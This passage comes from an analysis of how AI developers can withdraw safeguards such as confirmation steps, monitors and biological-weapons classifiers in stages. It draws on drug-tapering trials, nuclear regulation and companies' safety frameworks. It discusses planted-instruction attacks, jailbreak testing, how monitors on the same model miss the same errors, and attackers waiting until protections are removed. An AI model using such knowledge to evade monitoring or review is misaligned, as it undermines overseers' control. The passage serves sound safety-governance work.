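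None of these cases demonstrates a rebound, but this is only mildly reassuring. None of them included people who had never had the restriction, and without such a group, a rebound would look the same as an ordinary return of the harm.

### Covering the exit

A developer often can't tell in advance whether harm will rebound, so it should prepare for a rebound as doctors do when a patient stops denosumab. The company in the running example could replace the confirmation step with a way to undo mistakes. For the first six weeks, it would keep all deleted data and hold each large payment for a day.

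The cover has to be strong enough to prevent the harm it is meant for. Raloxifene was too weak for the patients who switched to it. The cover should also fail in different circumstances from the safeguards that remain. A second monitor built on the same model as the first, for example, would probably miss the same errors. The cover also needs an end date. If the company is still unwilling to remove it after six weeks, the company has replaced the safeguard instead of retiring it, and should judge the cover as a replacement.

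This cover also gives the company an early measurement, as the blood tests do after patients stop denosumab. If risk returns to 20 wrong actions a week, the company should expect about 120 over six weeks, give or take about 20 by chance. If customers undo 210, risk has risen above its old level, and the company learns this before most of the damage becomes permanent. The count will be too low if customers don't notice every error, so the company should also check a sample of completed actions itself.

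People who depend on the safeguard need enough notice to rebuild whatever they gave up. A hospital that stopped keeping its own backups might need two months to start again. The company should tell customers exactly which protection is ending and what they would have to do to replace it. A hospital told only that "we are streamlining confirmations" would not know that it needs backups. Attackers may also read a public notice, so the company could write to its customers directly and have replacement protection in place before the news spreads.

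The company then has to decide how long to watch for a rebound. That depends on how quickly the harm would appear, which the medical cases show is easy to misjudge. Two weeks after a course of acid-suppressing drugs can be too soon to see a rebound. When patients stop taking denosumab, vertebral fractures typically occur 6 to 18 months after the last injection, with a median of 10 months, according to Anastasilakis and colleagues. A doctor who found no fractures at three months would have learned nothing about this risk, because the last dose would still have been working.

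For the same reason, the company should count its observation period from when the cover ends. Suppose customers discover 95% of wrong deletions within ten weeks, often when they close their books for the quarter. If the cover lasts six weeks, the company should watch until at least week 16 after removing the step. Results from the first six weeks would reflect the cover's protection, so they couldn't show that the removal was safe.

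Other safeguards need very different watch periods. Users will complain about offensive text within days, while a victim of fraud may not notice until a bank statement arrives. For a classifier against biological weapons, no practical watch period is long enough, because an attacker might take a year or more to act on what a model revealed.

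## Withdraw in stages, one safeguard at a time

Suppose the company has found another defence against planted instructions, its tests have gone well, and it wants to retire the confirmation step. Its forecast of 20 wrong actions a week could still be badly off. If the true number is 200 and the company removes the step all at once, every customer is exposed before anyone can react. Removing the step gradually limits the damage, provided the company decides in advance which results would let it continue and which would make it restore the step.

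### The five stages

The company starts in shadow mode, then narrows the step. Next it removes the step for a small random share of customers, then for larger shares, and finally for everyone except a holdout, a randomly chosen group that keeps the step. The table shows an example plan.

| Stage | Weeks | Wrong actions expected | Turn back at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | 4 | 16 caught among routine actions | 25 |
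| Confirm only the riskiest 5% of actions | 4 | 32 carried out | 45 |
| No step for 1% of customers | 2 | 0.4 in that group | 3 |
| No step for 10% | 4 | 8 in that group | 15 |
| No step for 50% | 4 | 40 in that group | 54 |
| No step for 95%, with a 5% holdout | 16 or more | 76 every four weeks | 95 in four weeks |

If the forecast is right, the count has at most about a 1 in 50 chance of reaching any one of these limits. Over the whole withdrawal, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 1 in 10, and a false alarm would delay the company by a few weeks. The company has to stay below the limit for the full period before it moves on, however good the first week looks. It can turn back at any time, and a single disastrous error, such as sending a hospital's records to a stranger, should be enough reason to do so, whatever the count.

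In shadow mode, customers still confirm everything while software marks the 95% of actions that the company considers routine and plans to stop asking about. About five of the 20 weekly errors are in this group, and customers should catch four of them. If they catch 25 in four weeks instead of 16, the "routine" actions are riskier than the company thought, and it should revise which actions count as routine before removing any confirmations. This stage adds no risk, so there is nothing to restore. But it can't reveal the errors that customers miss, or how they will behave once the company stops asking them to confirm.

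Narrowing the confirmation step shows whether routine actions go wrong more often without confirmation, and whether people read 50,000 prompts more carefully than a million. It doesn't show how often the unusual actions would go wrong, because people still confirm those. If the count reaches 45, the company brings back confirmation for every action. For a classifier against biological weapons, withdrawal should probably stop at this stage, because random removal would be too dangerous.

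The company then removes what is left of the step for 1% of customers, who generate about 10,000 actions a week. At the forecast rate of 20 errors per million actions, it should expect 0.2 errors a week. The chance of seeing at least one error in *w* weeks is 1 − e^(−0.2*w*), which takes 15 weeks to reach 95%. One week without errors is therefore very little evidence that the forecast is right, because it would happen 37% of the time even if the model made five times as many errors as forecast.

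The 1% stage is still useful for finding large failures. If customers' software breaks without the confirmation and one action in 2,000 goes wrong, the company should see about ten errors in two weeks and will almost certainly reach the limit of three. It would then restore the narrowed step for those customers. Two uneventful weeks are enough reason to try 10%, but they are not evidence that full removal is safe.

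At 10%, the company expects two errors a week, so it has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within a week and a half. Detecting a moderate increase takes more data. If harm rebounded to 35 wrong actions per million, as in the previous section's example, the count would reach its limit within four weeks only 43% of the time at 10%, but about 98% of the time at 50%. The company therefore includes a 50% stage, even though it lets through about 40 wrong actions when everything goes to plan. At both stages, comparison with customers who still have the step helps the company tell whether a rise came from the removal or from something that affected everyone. If either count reaches its limit, the company restores the narrowed step for the whole group.

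After full removal, the company can keep making that comparison with the holdout. People in a 5% holdout would reject about eight wrong actions every three months. That is too few to measure the model's error rate precisely, but enough to notice if it triples. A developer retiring a classifier can also leave it running in shadow mode for users outside the holdout.

### Fast checks and slow outcomes

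Doctors have tested similar rules for withdrawing blood-pressure drugs. In the British OPTiMISE trial, researchers randomly assigned 569 people aged 80 or over, all taking at least two such drugs, to stop one or continue as usual. Doctors checked blood pressure after four weeks and restarted the drug if it stayed above 150/90 or the patient had an adverse event. By 12 weeks, about a third of the people who had stopped were taking the drug again. The researchers still considered the approach workable, which suggests that developers should treat restoring a safeguard as normal and plan for it.

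The effect of stopping treatment differed between drugs, which the average didn't show. Each doctor had chosen which drug to remove before learning the patient's group. Sheppard, Lown and colleagues (2021), in *Blood Pressure Changes Following Antihypertensive Medication Reduction*, could therefore compare people who stopped a drug with people whose doctors had chosen the same type of drug but who kept taking it. Stopping a calcium channel blocker raised systolic pressure (the upper reading) by about 5 points, while stopping a beta-blocker didn't raise it. These results were exploratory and came from small groups, but a developer still shouldn't assume that the next filter can be removed without problems because the last one was.

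Sheppard, Temple and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of antihypertensive deprescribing on hospitalisation and mortality*, followed nearly all the participants for a median of four years. Among survivors in the reduction group, 51% were still taking fewer drugs than at the start. In the reduction group as a whole, 72% had died or been admitted to hospital, compared with 77% under usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a large increase in this combined outcome is unlikely. But the change in the number of drugs differed between the groups by only about a third of a drug per person, so any harm from stopping would be harder to detect. For strokes alone, the interval was wider, from 0.40 to 2.06.

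The researchers also analyzed the results without people who had restarted a drug in the first 12 weeks, and stopping looked better, with a hazard ratio of 0.80. This comparison is less reliable because the people who had to restart were probably at higher risk. A company would similarly overestimate how safe it was to remove a safeguard if it counted only the customers who never needed it restored.

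OPTIMISE2, the larger trial that Carr and colleagues describe, aims to enrol 3,014 people and withdraw several drugs from each, one at a time. The doctor writes a plan in advance, stops one drug, and checks blood pressure four weeks later before stopping the next. If the pressure is too high, the patient returns a week later for another reading, and the doctor decides whether to restart the drug. Patients stop most drugs outright, because the four-week check should catch any effect. But stopping beta-blockers or clonidine can cause a rebound, so doctors may reduce the dose first. Partway through the original trial, doctors began withdrawing beta-blockers gradually, after an adverse event that stopping one abruptly may have caused.

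Blood pressure changes within weeks, but a stroke may come much later. OPTIMISE2 therefore uses blood pressure to decide on the next step, and emergency admissions and deaths over a year to judge the whole policy. The company also needs an early measure and a later one. If customers take up to ten weeks to notice a wrong deletion, their complaints will arrive too late to guide a four-week stage. Reviewers would have to check completed actions quickly, while the exit cover still allows the company to undo them. The company could then use later complaints to see how many errors the reviewers had missed.

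### How long to watch

Trials of antipsychotic drugs show how much a result can depend on when researchers measure it. These drugs reduce hallucinations and delusions, but they can cause sedation, weight gain and emotional numbness. The RADAR trial tested whether gradually reducing the dose would improve people's social lives without causing too many relapses. It enrolled 253 people in England with schizophrenia or another recurrent psychotic disorder. In the reduction group, doctors lowered the dose every two months, in most cases aiming to reach zero within 12 to 18 months.

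Moncrieff, Crellin and colleagues (2023) report in *Antipsychotic dose reduction and discontinuation versus maintenance treatment in people with schizophrenia* that social functioning was no better in the reduction group after two years. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 2 points worse to 2 points better, and the researchers had considered 4 points the smallest difference that mattered, so this is fairly good evidence against a useful gain at two years. In the reduction group, 25% relapsed badly enough to need hospital care, compared with 13% of the maintenance group. The gap exceeded the margin of 10 percentage points that the researchers had set in advance. With milder relapses included, the figures were 41% and 22%. The lack of improvement is more convincing because Joanna Moncrieff, who led the trial, was one of the critics of ANTLER, and her team had expected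 functioning to improve.

MESIFOS, an earlier Dutch trial, seemed at first to have a similar result. It enrolled 128 people who had recovered from a first episode of psychosis. By the end of the 18-month experiment, 43% of those who reduced or stopped their drugs had relapsed, compared with 21% of those who continued, and functioning was no better. *Recovery in Remitted First-Episode Psychosis at 7 Years of Follow-up* (Wunderink, Nieboer and colleagues, 2013) then followed up 103 of the participants. By about the third year, the share who had relapsed at least once was similar in both groups. At seven years, 40.4% of the reduction group had recovered, compared with 17.6% of the continuation group. Recovery meant six months with few symptoms and adequate everyday functioning. Symptoms were similar in the two groups, so the difference came from functioning.

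Critics have good reasons to doubt that the early reduction caused this. The comparison rests on 21 recoveries in one group and nine in the other, the researchers had not registered the seven-year outcome in advance, and doctors had treated everyone as they saw fit for more than five years. At the start, more of the reduction group had regular work (54% against 36%) and fewer had a schizophrenia diagnosis (37% against 51%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but both could have helped the reduction group.

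Aftab (2024), in *Making sense of the literature on antipsychotics and long-term functioning*, gives three possible explanations for the result. Reducing the drugs early may have brought a benefit that took years to appear. The result may be due to chance, or to something else that happened in the uncontrolled years. Or the benefit may have come from staying on lower doses, since the reduction group was still taking about 40% less in the last two years. Aftab argues that only repeated trials could show which explanation is correct.

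The closest repeat so far is HAMLETT, a larger Dutch trial reported in *Early Dose Reduction or Discontinuation vs Maintenance Antipsychotics After First Psychotic Episode* (Sommer, de Beer and colleagues, 2025). It enrolled 347 people and registered its long-term outcomes in advance. People who reduced or stopped their antipsychotics relapsed more in the first year, but researchers rated their functioning higher after three and four years. The patients' own ratings, the main outcome, never differed between the groups. The two groups had taken similar doses since the first year, so Sommer and colleagues suspect that patients learned something from a supervised attempt to stop.

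That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Aftab's commentary, *Antipsychotic tapering appears to help long-term in a new trial*, points out that researchers had assessed only 98 of the 347 people at four years, partly because the study was still running. Another trial had the opposite result. Ten years after it began, 39% of people who had stopped the antipsychotic quetiapine had a poor outcome, compared with 21% of those who had continued. The later benefit is only a possibility, unlike the extra relapses in the first year or two, which are well established.

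A developer who stops monitoring after the first results could therefore miss a delayed harm or mistake a temporary harm for a permanent one. But longer monitoring helps only if the groups being compared are still treated differently. In HAMLETT, 27% of the people assigned to continue the drug had stopped taking it completely by the end of the six-month intervention. After that, the trial could show the effects of having once tried to stop, but it provided little evidence about the effects of being off the drug.

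An AI company can keep its groups separate because it controls which customers have the safeguard. It should prevent staff from quietly changing the setting for holdout customers and keep the holdout until slow harms have had time to appear. In the running example, that takes at least the 16 weeks calculated in the previous section. If customers gradually learn to write clearer instructions without the step, the company might need six months or more to see the improvement.

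### Why the last steps of a taper can matter most

Halving a drug's dose rarely halves its effect. Many drugs work by attaching to receptors on cells, and the share of receptors occupied is roughly *D*/(*D* + *K*), where *D* is the dose and *K* is the dose that occupies half of them. Suppose *K* is 1 mg. Cutting the dose from 8 mg to 4 mg lowers occupancy only from 89% to 80%, while cutting the last 1 mg lowers it from 50% to zero.

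Moncrieff and Horowitz (2025), in *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics*, cite an analysis that fits this pattern. Daily doses above the equivalent of 5 mg of risperidone, a common antipsychotic, added little protection against relapse, but relapse risk rose steeply below 2.5 mg. They suggest that long-term users cut 5% to 10% of their current dose each month, so the cuts shrink as the dose falls. At 10% a month, the dose would take almost four years to reach 1% of its starting level.

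No trial has tested that schedule. In GARMED, a Taiwanese trial, people cut their dose by 25% every six months and relapsed no more often than those who continued. But the trial didn't aim for anyone to stop completely, so it left out the steps that should be riskiest. Researchers disagree about whether slow tapering prevents relapses. A reanalysis of trials of paliperidone, another antipsychotic, found that the speed of withdrawal made no difference. Moncrieff and Horowitz object that the method hid a real difference, because people prescribed tablets often skip them even when they are meant to continue. In RADAR and HAMLETT, people who reduced their dose gradually still relapsed more often than those who continued, so gradual reduction is at best a partial protection.

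The confirmation step has a similar curve. Dropping the first 95% of confirmations lets through only four of the 16 errors that people catch each week, while dropping the last 5% lets through the other 12. A manager who measured progress by the number of prompts removed would think the withdrawal was nearly finished while three quarters of the protection was still in place. The plan above therefore narrows the step in one move, then removes the remaining confirmations in stages, a random share at a time.

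Random checks can work the same way. Suppose a developer reviews a random share *c* of requests and bans anyone it catches attempting misuse. If an attacker needs 20 attempts, the chance of a ban is 1 − (1 − *c*)^20, assuming reviewers recognise every attempt they see.

| Share of requests reviewed | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |
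| 0% | 0% |

The developer could cut reviews from 50% to 10% and lose little protection, but cutting them from 10% to zero would remove nearly all of it.

If attackers can open many accounts and look for one without the safeguard, though, removing it from the first few percent of accounts may eliminate most of its protection. Before choosing the stages, a developer should therefore estimate how much protection is lost as its own safeguard is removed from more traffic. Each stage should remove roughly the same amount of protection, even if the stages cover very different shares of traffic.

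### How a staged withdrawal can fail

Two teams that withdraw different safeguards at the same time may miss the effect of losing both. Suppose one team has removed the confirmation step for a random 10% of customers, and another has removed a monitor for a separately chosen 10%. Only about 1% of customers then have neither. In the earlier example, wrong actions rose from 4 per million with one safeguard to 20 per million with neither, but that 1% of customers would see only one wrong action every five weeks. Both teams would see good results until both removals were complete. Anthropic's engineer had a milder version of this problem after removing several parts of a harness at once. A company with several teams needs one shared schedule, with enough time between withdrawals to see the effect of each.

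A new model may also arrive during the withdrawal, since the stages before full removal take 18 weeks and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 about three months after Fable 5. The comparison between random groups would still be fair if both got the new model, but the limits in the plan would be out of date. Suppose the new model makes half as many errors, while careless instructions from customers raise that lower number by three quarters. The company would see 17.5 wrong actions per million, below its forecast of 20, and miss the rebound. After an update, the company should pause the withdrawal, measure how often the new model attempts wrong actions, set new limits and restart the current stage. If the safeguard blocks misuse, the company should also repeat the attack tests.

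Attackers who notice that the step has been removed for some customers have a reason to wait until it is removed for everyone. Good results at 10% or even 50% removal are therefore weak evidence about deliberate attacks after full removal. The company should pay testers to attack the version without the step before each increase, and have staff ready to respond in the first weeks after full removal. If attacks jump, it should restore the step at once instead of waiting for the four-week count to reach 95.

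The company also needs to test its restore switch before an emergency. By then, customers' software may no longer accept confirmation requests, and the employees who understood the system may have left. During the 1% stage, the company could restore the confirmation step for a day, plant a few wrong actions in test accounts, and time how long it takes before people can stop them again. It should repeat the drill at 50%, because a system that handles 10,000 actions a week may fail at 500,000.

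Evidence from RADAR suggests that people can recover well when treatment resumes promptly. *The association between relapse and the outcome of schizophrenia* (Moncrieff, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) compared the 82 participants who relapsed with the 171 who didn't. After two years, the groups showed no significant difference in how their social functioning, quality of life or symptoms had changed, although more of those who relapsed had left work or education. Many participants missed the final assessments. *Does relapse matter?*, a commentary on the study, adds that people who join such a trial are probably in close touch with services and quick to return to treatment. The result may not hold for people who go without help for longer.

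Restoring the confirmation step can prevent further errors, but it won't recover a deleted database once the exit cover has ended. At a rate of 35 a week, about five more wrong actions would get through on each day spent repairing the switch.

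## Decide, publish the reasons and keep the way back open

At the end of a staged withdrawal, the company decides whether to leave the confirmation step off, bring it back for risky actions only, or restore it completely. By then it has a good estimate of the added harm, but it can't work out from that estimate how much harm to accept or who should have the authority to accept it. If the company leaves those questions until the results are in, the team that wants the step gone will probably answer them.

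### The least evidence for each kind of safeguard

There doesn't seem to be an official standard for retiring an AI safeguard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists nine common elements, including when to halt a model's release and how to update the policy itself, but none covers withdrawing a safeguard.

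The table below is a synthesis of the medical and AI evidence, not an existing standard. It lists the minimum evidence that seems defensible, so some cases will need more.

| What the safeguard does | To narrow it | To retire it | Who signs | What reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up for the model's mistakes | The model's error rate, before anyone intervenes, on the cases to be released | A random live test that meets a margin set in advance, and a replacement for any other function worth keeping | The product's manager and a safety lead who does not report to that manager | Errors reach a preset limit, or a new model arrives and nobody has repeated the test |
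| Limits ordinary misuse | A shadow-mode run, expert reading of the released requests, and attack tests on the narrower version | Attack tests showing that the safeguard adds little at any relevant skill level, or that another one stops the same attacks | The heads of safety and security, each with a veto | Attacks jump, a working method becomes public, or the other safeguard weakens |
| Guards against catastrophe | The same, plus a miss rate no worse than the old version's under expert attack | Proof that the model lacks the ability with every protection off, or a replacement that does at least as well under expert attack | The chief executive and the board, after an outside reviewer has seen the full evidence | Credible doubt about any part of the evidence, without waiting for harm |

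A company could meet the first row's standard for retirement in a few months. For the last row, developers of leading models will probably need a replacement, because they no longer argue that their models lack dangerous biological abilities.

Strict rules for removal may discourage developers from adding safeguards in the first place. An engineer who expects to need a board vote to remove a filter may decide not to build it. This is a good reason to keep the requirements in the first row light. Developers can also make later removal easier by writing down, when they add a safeguard, which harm it is meant to prevent and how they will measure whether it still helps.

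The signatures matter because the people who run a product feel the burden of a safeguard every day, and few companies have anyone whose job is to challenge them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%.

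Outside review is new but workable. METR based its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information. A similar arrangement would suit a biology classifier, since a reviewer could check its miss rate without publishing a guide to evading the classifier.

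### How the US nuclear regulator relaxes a protection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a rule for this kind of decision since 1998. Regulatory Guide 1.174, revised in 2018, covers requests by power plant operators to change the conditions of their licences. An operator might ask to test a pump less often or to keep a backup generator out of service for longer during repairs.

The operator calculates how much the change would raise the chance of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to fail. The regulator then compares the increase with fixed limits.

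| Added chance of core damage, per reactor per year | How the regulator treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, even without a full calculation of the plant's total risk, unless that total looks much too high |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not consider it |

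If each of the roughly 90 reactors in the United States had a total risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, about one core would be damaged per century. A second set of limits, ten times stricter, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

The change has to meet the limits and also preserve defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one failure can't cause a disaster. The guide warns against relying too heavily on procedures to make up for missing equipment, and against leaving layers that a single cause could disable together. An AI developer would make the first mistake by replacing a classifier with an instruction to staff to be vigilant, and the second by relying on two monitors built on the same model.

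The operator must also keep adequate safety margins, track the combined effect of successive changes, and monitor the plant afterwards to catch unexpected deterioration. The request includes the monitoring plan, so the regulator sees it before the protection changes.

The regulator's limits on a single change are 1% and 10% of its limit on total risk, and the company in the running example could use the same proportions. If the company will tolerate at most 100 wrong actions a week, as many as last year's system let through, it should normally reject a change that adds more than 10. Retiring the confirmation step fails this test because it adds 16, but narrowing the step to the riskiest 5% of actions passes because it adds four, for a total of eight.

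That may be too strict for mistakes that cost $1,000 each, when retiring the step would save customers 1,400 hours a week. The regulator chose its proportions for accidents that could contaminate a region, and it doesn't let a plant offset a large increase in risk with large savings. The same strictness seems right for a classifier against biological weapons.

But AI developers can't do the first calculation for such a classifier. Nuclear engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that each layer of protection fails, drawing on decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. Nobody has comparable records on how often capable people try to build a weapon with an AI model, and the chance that a classifier fails can change overnight when somebody publishes a jailbreak. Reactor risk calculations also generally leave out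 sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is the main concern for a classifier.

Developers also haven't decided how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers they assessed scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because their thresholds used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Without a defined tolerance, a developer can't judge whether the added risk is acceptable, even if it estimates that risk perfectly.

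AI developers could partly solve this by measuring an event like core damage, which comes before harm to the public and is easier to estimate. Core damage doesn't always lead to that harm, because a damaged core can stay sealed inside the plant. For AI, the event could be a hired attacker getting a complete and correct answer to a dangerous question. Developers could limit how much a change may raise the number of such answers per thousand hours of expert effort. This would let them compare a classifier before and after they narrow it, though it wouldn't give them the probability of a catastrophe.

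### Reasons that are not evidence of safety

Cost, complaints and competition are legitimate reasons to want to remove a safeguard, but they aren't evidence that removing it is safe. A written decision should separate them from the evidence about safety.

Cost is the simplest case. The confirmations take up $56,000 worth of customers' time a week, whether removing them would add $16,000 of harm or $412,000. The saving helps decide how much harm is worth accepting, but it can't be used to estimate the harm.

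Complaints are useful evidence of false positives. The specialists who objected that Fable 5 refused to read a blog post had found a real fault, and developers can use reports like theirs to see where to narrow a classifier. But people report the requests a safeguard blocked, not the fraud it prevented, so a thousand complaints could come from a useless filter or from a valuable one with sloppy rules.

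Rivals' lower standards are harder to dismiss, because they can affect how much harm removing a mitigation would cause. Blocking a dangerous answer achieves less if anyone can get the same answer from another company's model. To use this as evidence, the developer has to show that the other model gives equally good help to the same people. Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5 in the tests described earlier, but that would make Fable's safeguards pointless only if Grok's answers were as useful to an attacker. The developer of the most capable model can rarely make this argument, because its model can give help that others can't.

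The argument also tends to become easier to make each time a developer acts on it. Once one developer lowers a safeguard to match a rival, a third can cite both as precedent.

### What developers' frameworks say about lowering safeguards

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, allowed a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The broader 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its protections if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's added contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary that quotes both clauses, accepts the idea but argues that a company in that position should warn the public, for instance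 by publishing how many deaths it expects to cause each year.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

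The unconditional list includes protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the details may change but it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time", including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. This is close to the right rule for replacing a mitigation, because it sets a minimum level of protection and leaves the method open. The policy also requires Anthropic to report noteworthy changes to its protections and how they affect overall risk. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. It should explain the narrowing of Fable 5's biology classifier, which happened after the August report's cut-off date.

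Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, must approve it too. The extra approval is sensible because this argument is the most open to abuse.

In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying development and release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If some competitors will soon have such a model and all of them have strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed those protections. The policy has no equivalent promise for when a close competitor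 lacks strong protections, which is when the pressure to relax safeguards would be greatest.

These clauses may soon matter. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". Anthropic says in its document on its newest released model that the model probably hasn't met the threshold.

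OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before the company deploys a model with a High capability, such as helping novices to create known biological threats. The framework, last revised in April 2025, also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI's conditions are the most specific of the three companies', but staying more protective than the rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no protection.

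Google DeepMind was vaguer. In its February 2025 framework, it warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, without setting conditions for dropping them. But Version 3.0, from later that year, defines its danger thresholds by the harm a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so a good record with the safeguards on can't move a model below a threshold.

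The companies' main argument is that caution by one developer can backfire. Anthropic reasons that if the careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

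Critics reply that a promise is worth little if it lapses under pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the pledges Anthropic abandoned include the one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position. It treats honesty about constraints as better than commitments a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

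The companies' argument is much stronger for pauses than for individual safeguards. A developer could lose its place at the frontier by pausing for a long time, but not by running a classifier that adds about 1% to its computing costs. If the classifier's false positives are driving customers away, the developer can narrow it.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, also gives a reason to think that safeguards spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that he instructed new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then took more interest in it. If he is right, rivals may also copy a company that withdraws a safeguard.

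Even the case about pauses now has some evidence against it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic held back its latest frontier model for six weeks to develop new protections. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay in January. No clause required the delay. Six weeks is short, but it shows that a leading developer can sometimes wait without its rivals' agreement.

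### Changes that developers do not announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how well changelogs and announcements show readers whether a developer has weakened its safety promises. He collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He then checked whether each material change was disclosed in the developer's own account of the revision.

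Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, and those eight contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, which counts a change as announced only if a reader could learn from the account what changed and in which direction, 64% were unannounced. Under a lenient standard, which only requires the account to mention that kind of commitment, 30% were unannounced. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them.

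Google DeepMind once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A later version refers only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite made 86 material changes, 58 of them silent under the strict standard. One change removed a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

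Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Of these changes, 70% were unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This difference could arise because people writing changelogs tend to describe the new measures they are proud of, rather than because they want to hide bad news. Either way, someone who reads only the announcements will think the frameworks are stronger than they are.

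The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakenings are just under half of all material changes. Zhu also counted any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening. Without those mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

The coding is a bigger limitation. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu adjudicated the disputed cases, and other Claude models checked the results. No second person coded anything independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers under study. The models' codes matched Zhu's well on which changes were material. They matched less well on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, and agreement there fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. In a sample of fifty cases, the strict rate was 52% and 55% using the two checking models' codes, and 58% using Zhu's. The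 exact figures could therefore be several points off, but the finding that many changes go unannounced seems reliable.

An account's detail mattered more than its form. A redline, which marks every edit, did best. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that had both a redline and a written changelog. The redline marked all five material changes, while the written accounts missed two. Anthropic (2026) publishes redlines for most recent versions on its policy page, but not for the February rewrite.

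The study covers only written promises, and many safeguards never appear in one. Google could add or remove default filters, and Anthropic could add or remove lines in Claude's system prompt, without changing a framework. These figures therefore don't measure how often developers withdraw a working safeguard without telling anyone.

### What the law requires when a safeguard changes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

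New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California law. It too requires developers who materially change their framework to publish the new version.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories assess their framework at least once a year and attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed. They send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

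None of these rules clearly requires a developer to announce that it has withdrawn one safeguard. In California, whether it must do so depends on how it wrote its framework. If the developer promised a particular classifier, it can't remove that classifier without either changing the framework and justifying the change, or violating the framework. If it promised only "appropriate mitigations", it can probably remove the classifier without telling the public, which gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. Anthropic's promise of equally robust protection may also be unenforceable under SB 53, because it is in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary, and the company addresses the law in a separate compliance document.

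The European code comes closest to covering a withdrawal. Signatories keep a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, they must finish the update before putting the change on the market. Retiring a biological-weapons classifier should trigger this duty if the report relied on the classifier, although a developer might argue that a separate filter isn't part of the model. The report goes to the AI Office, so the public might never hear about it.

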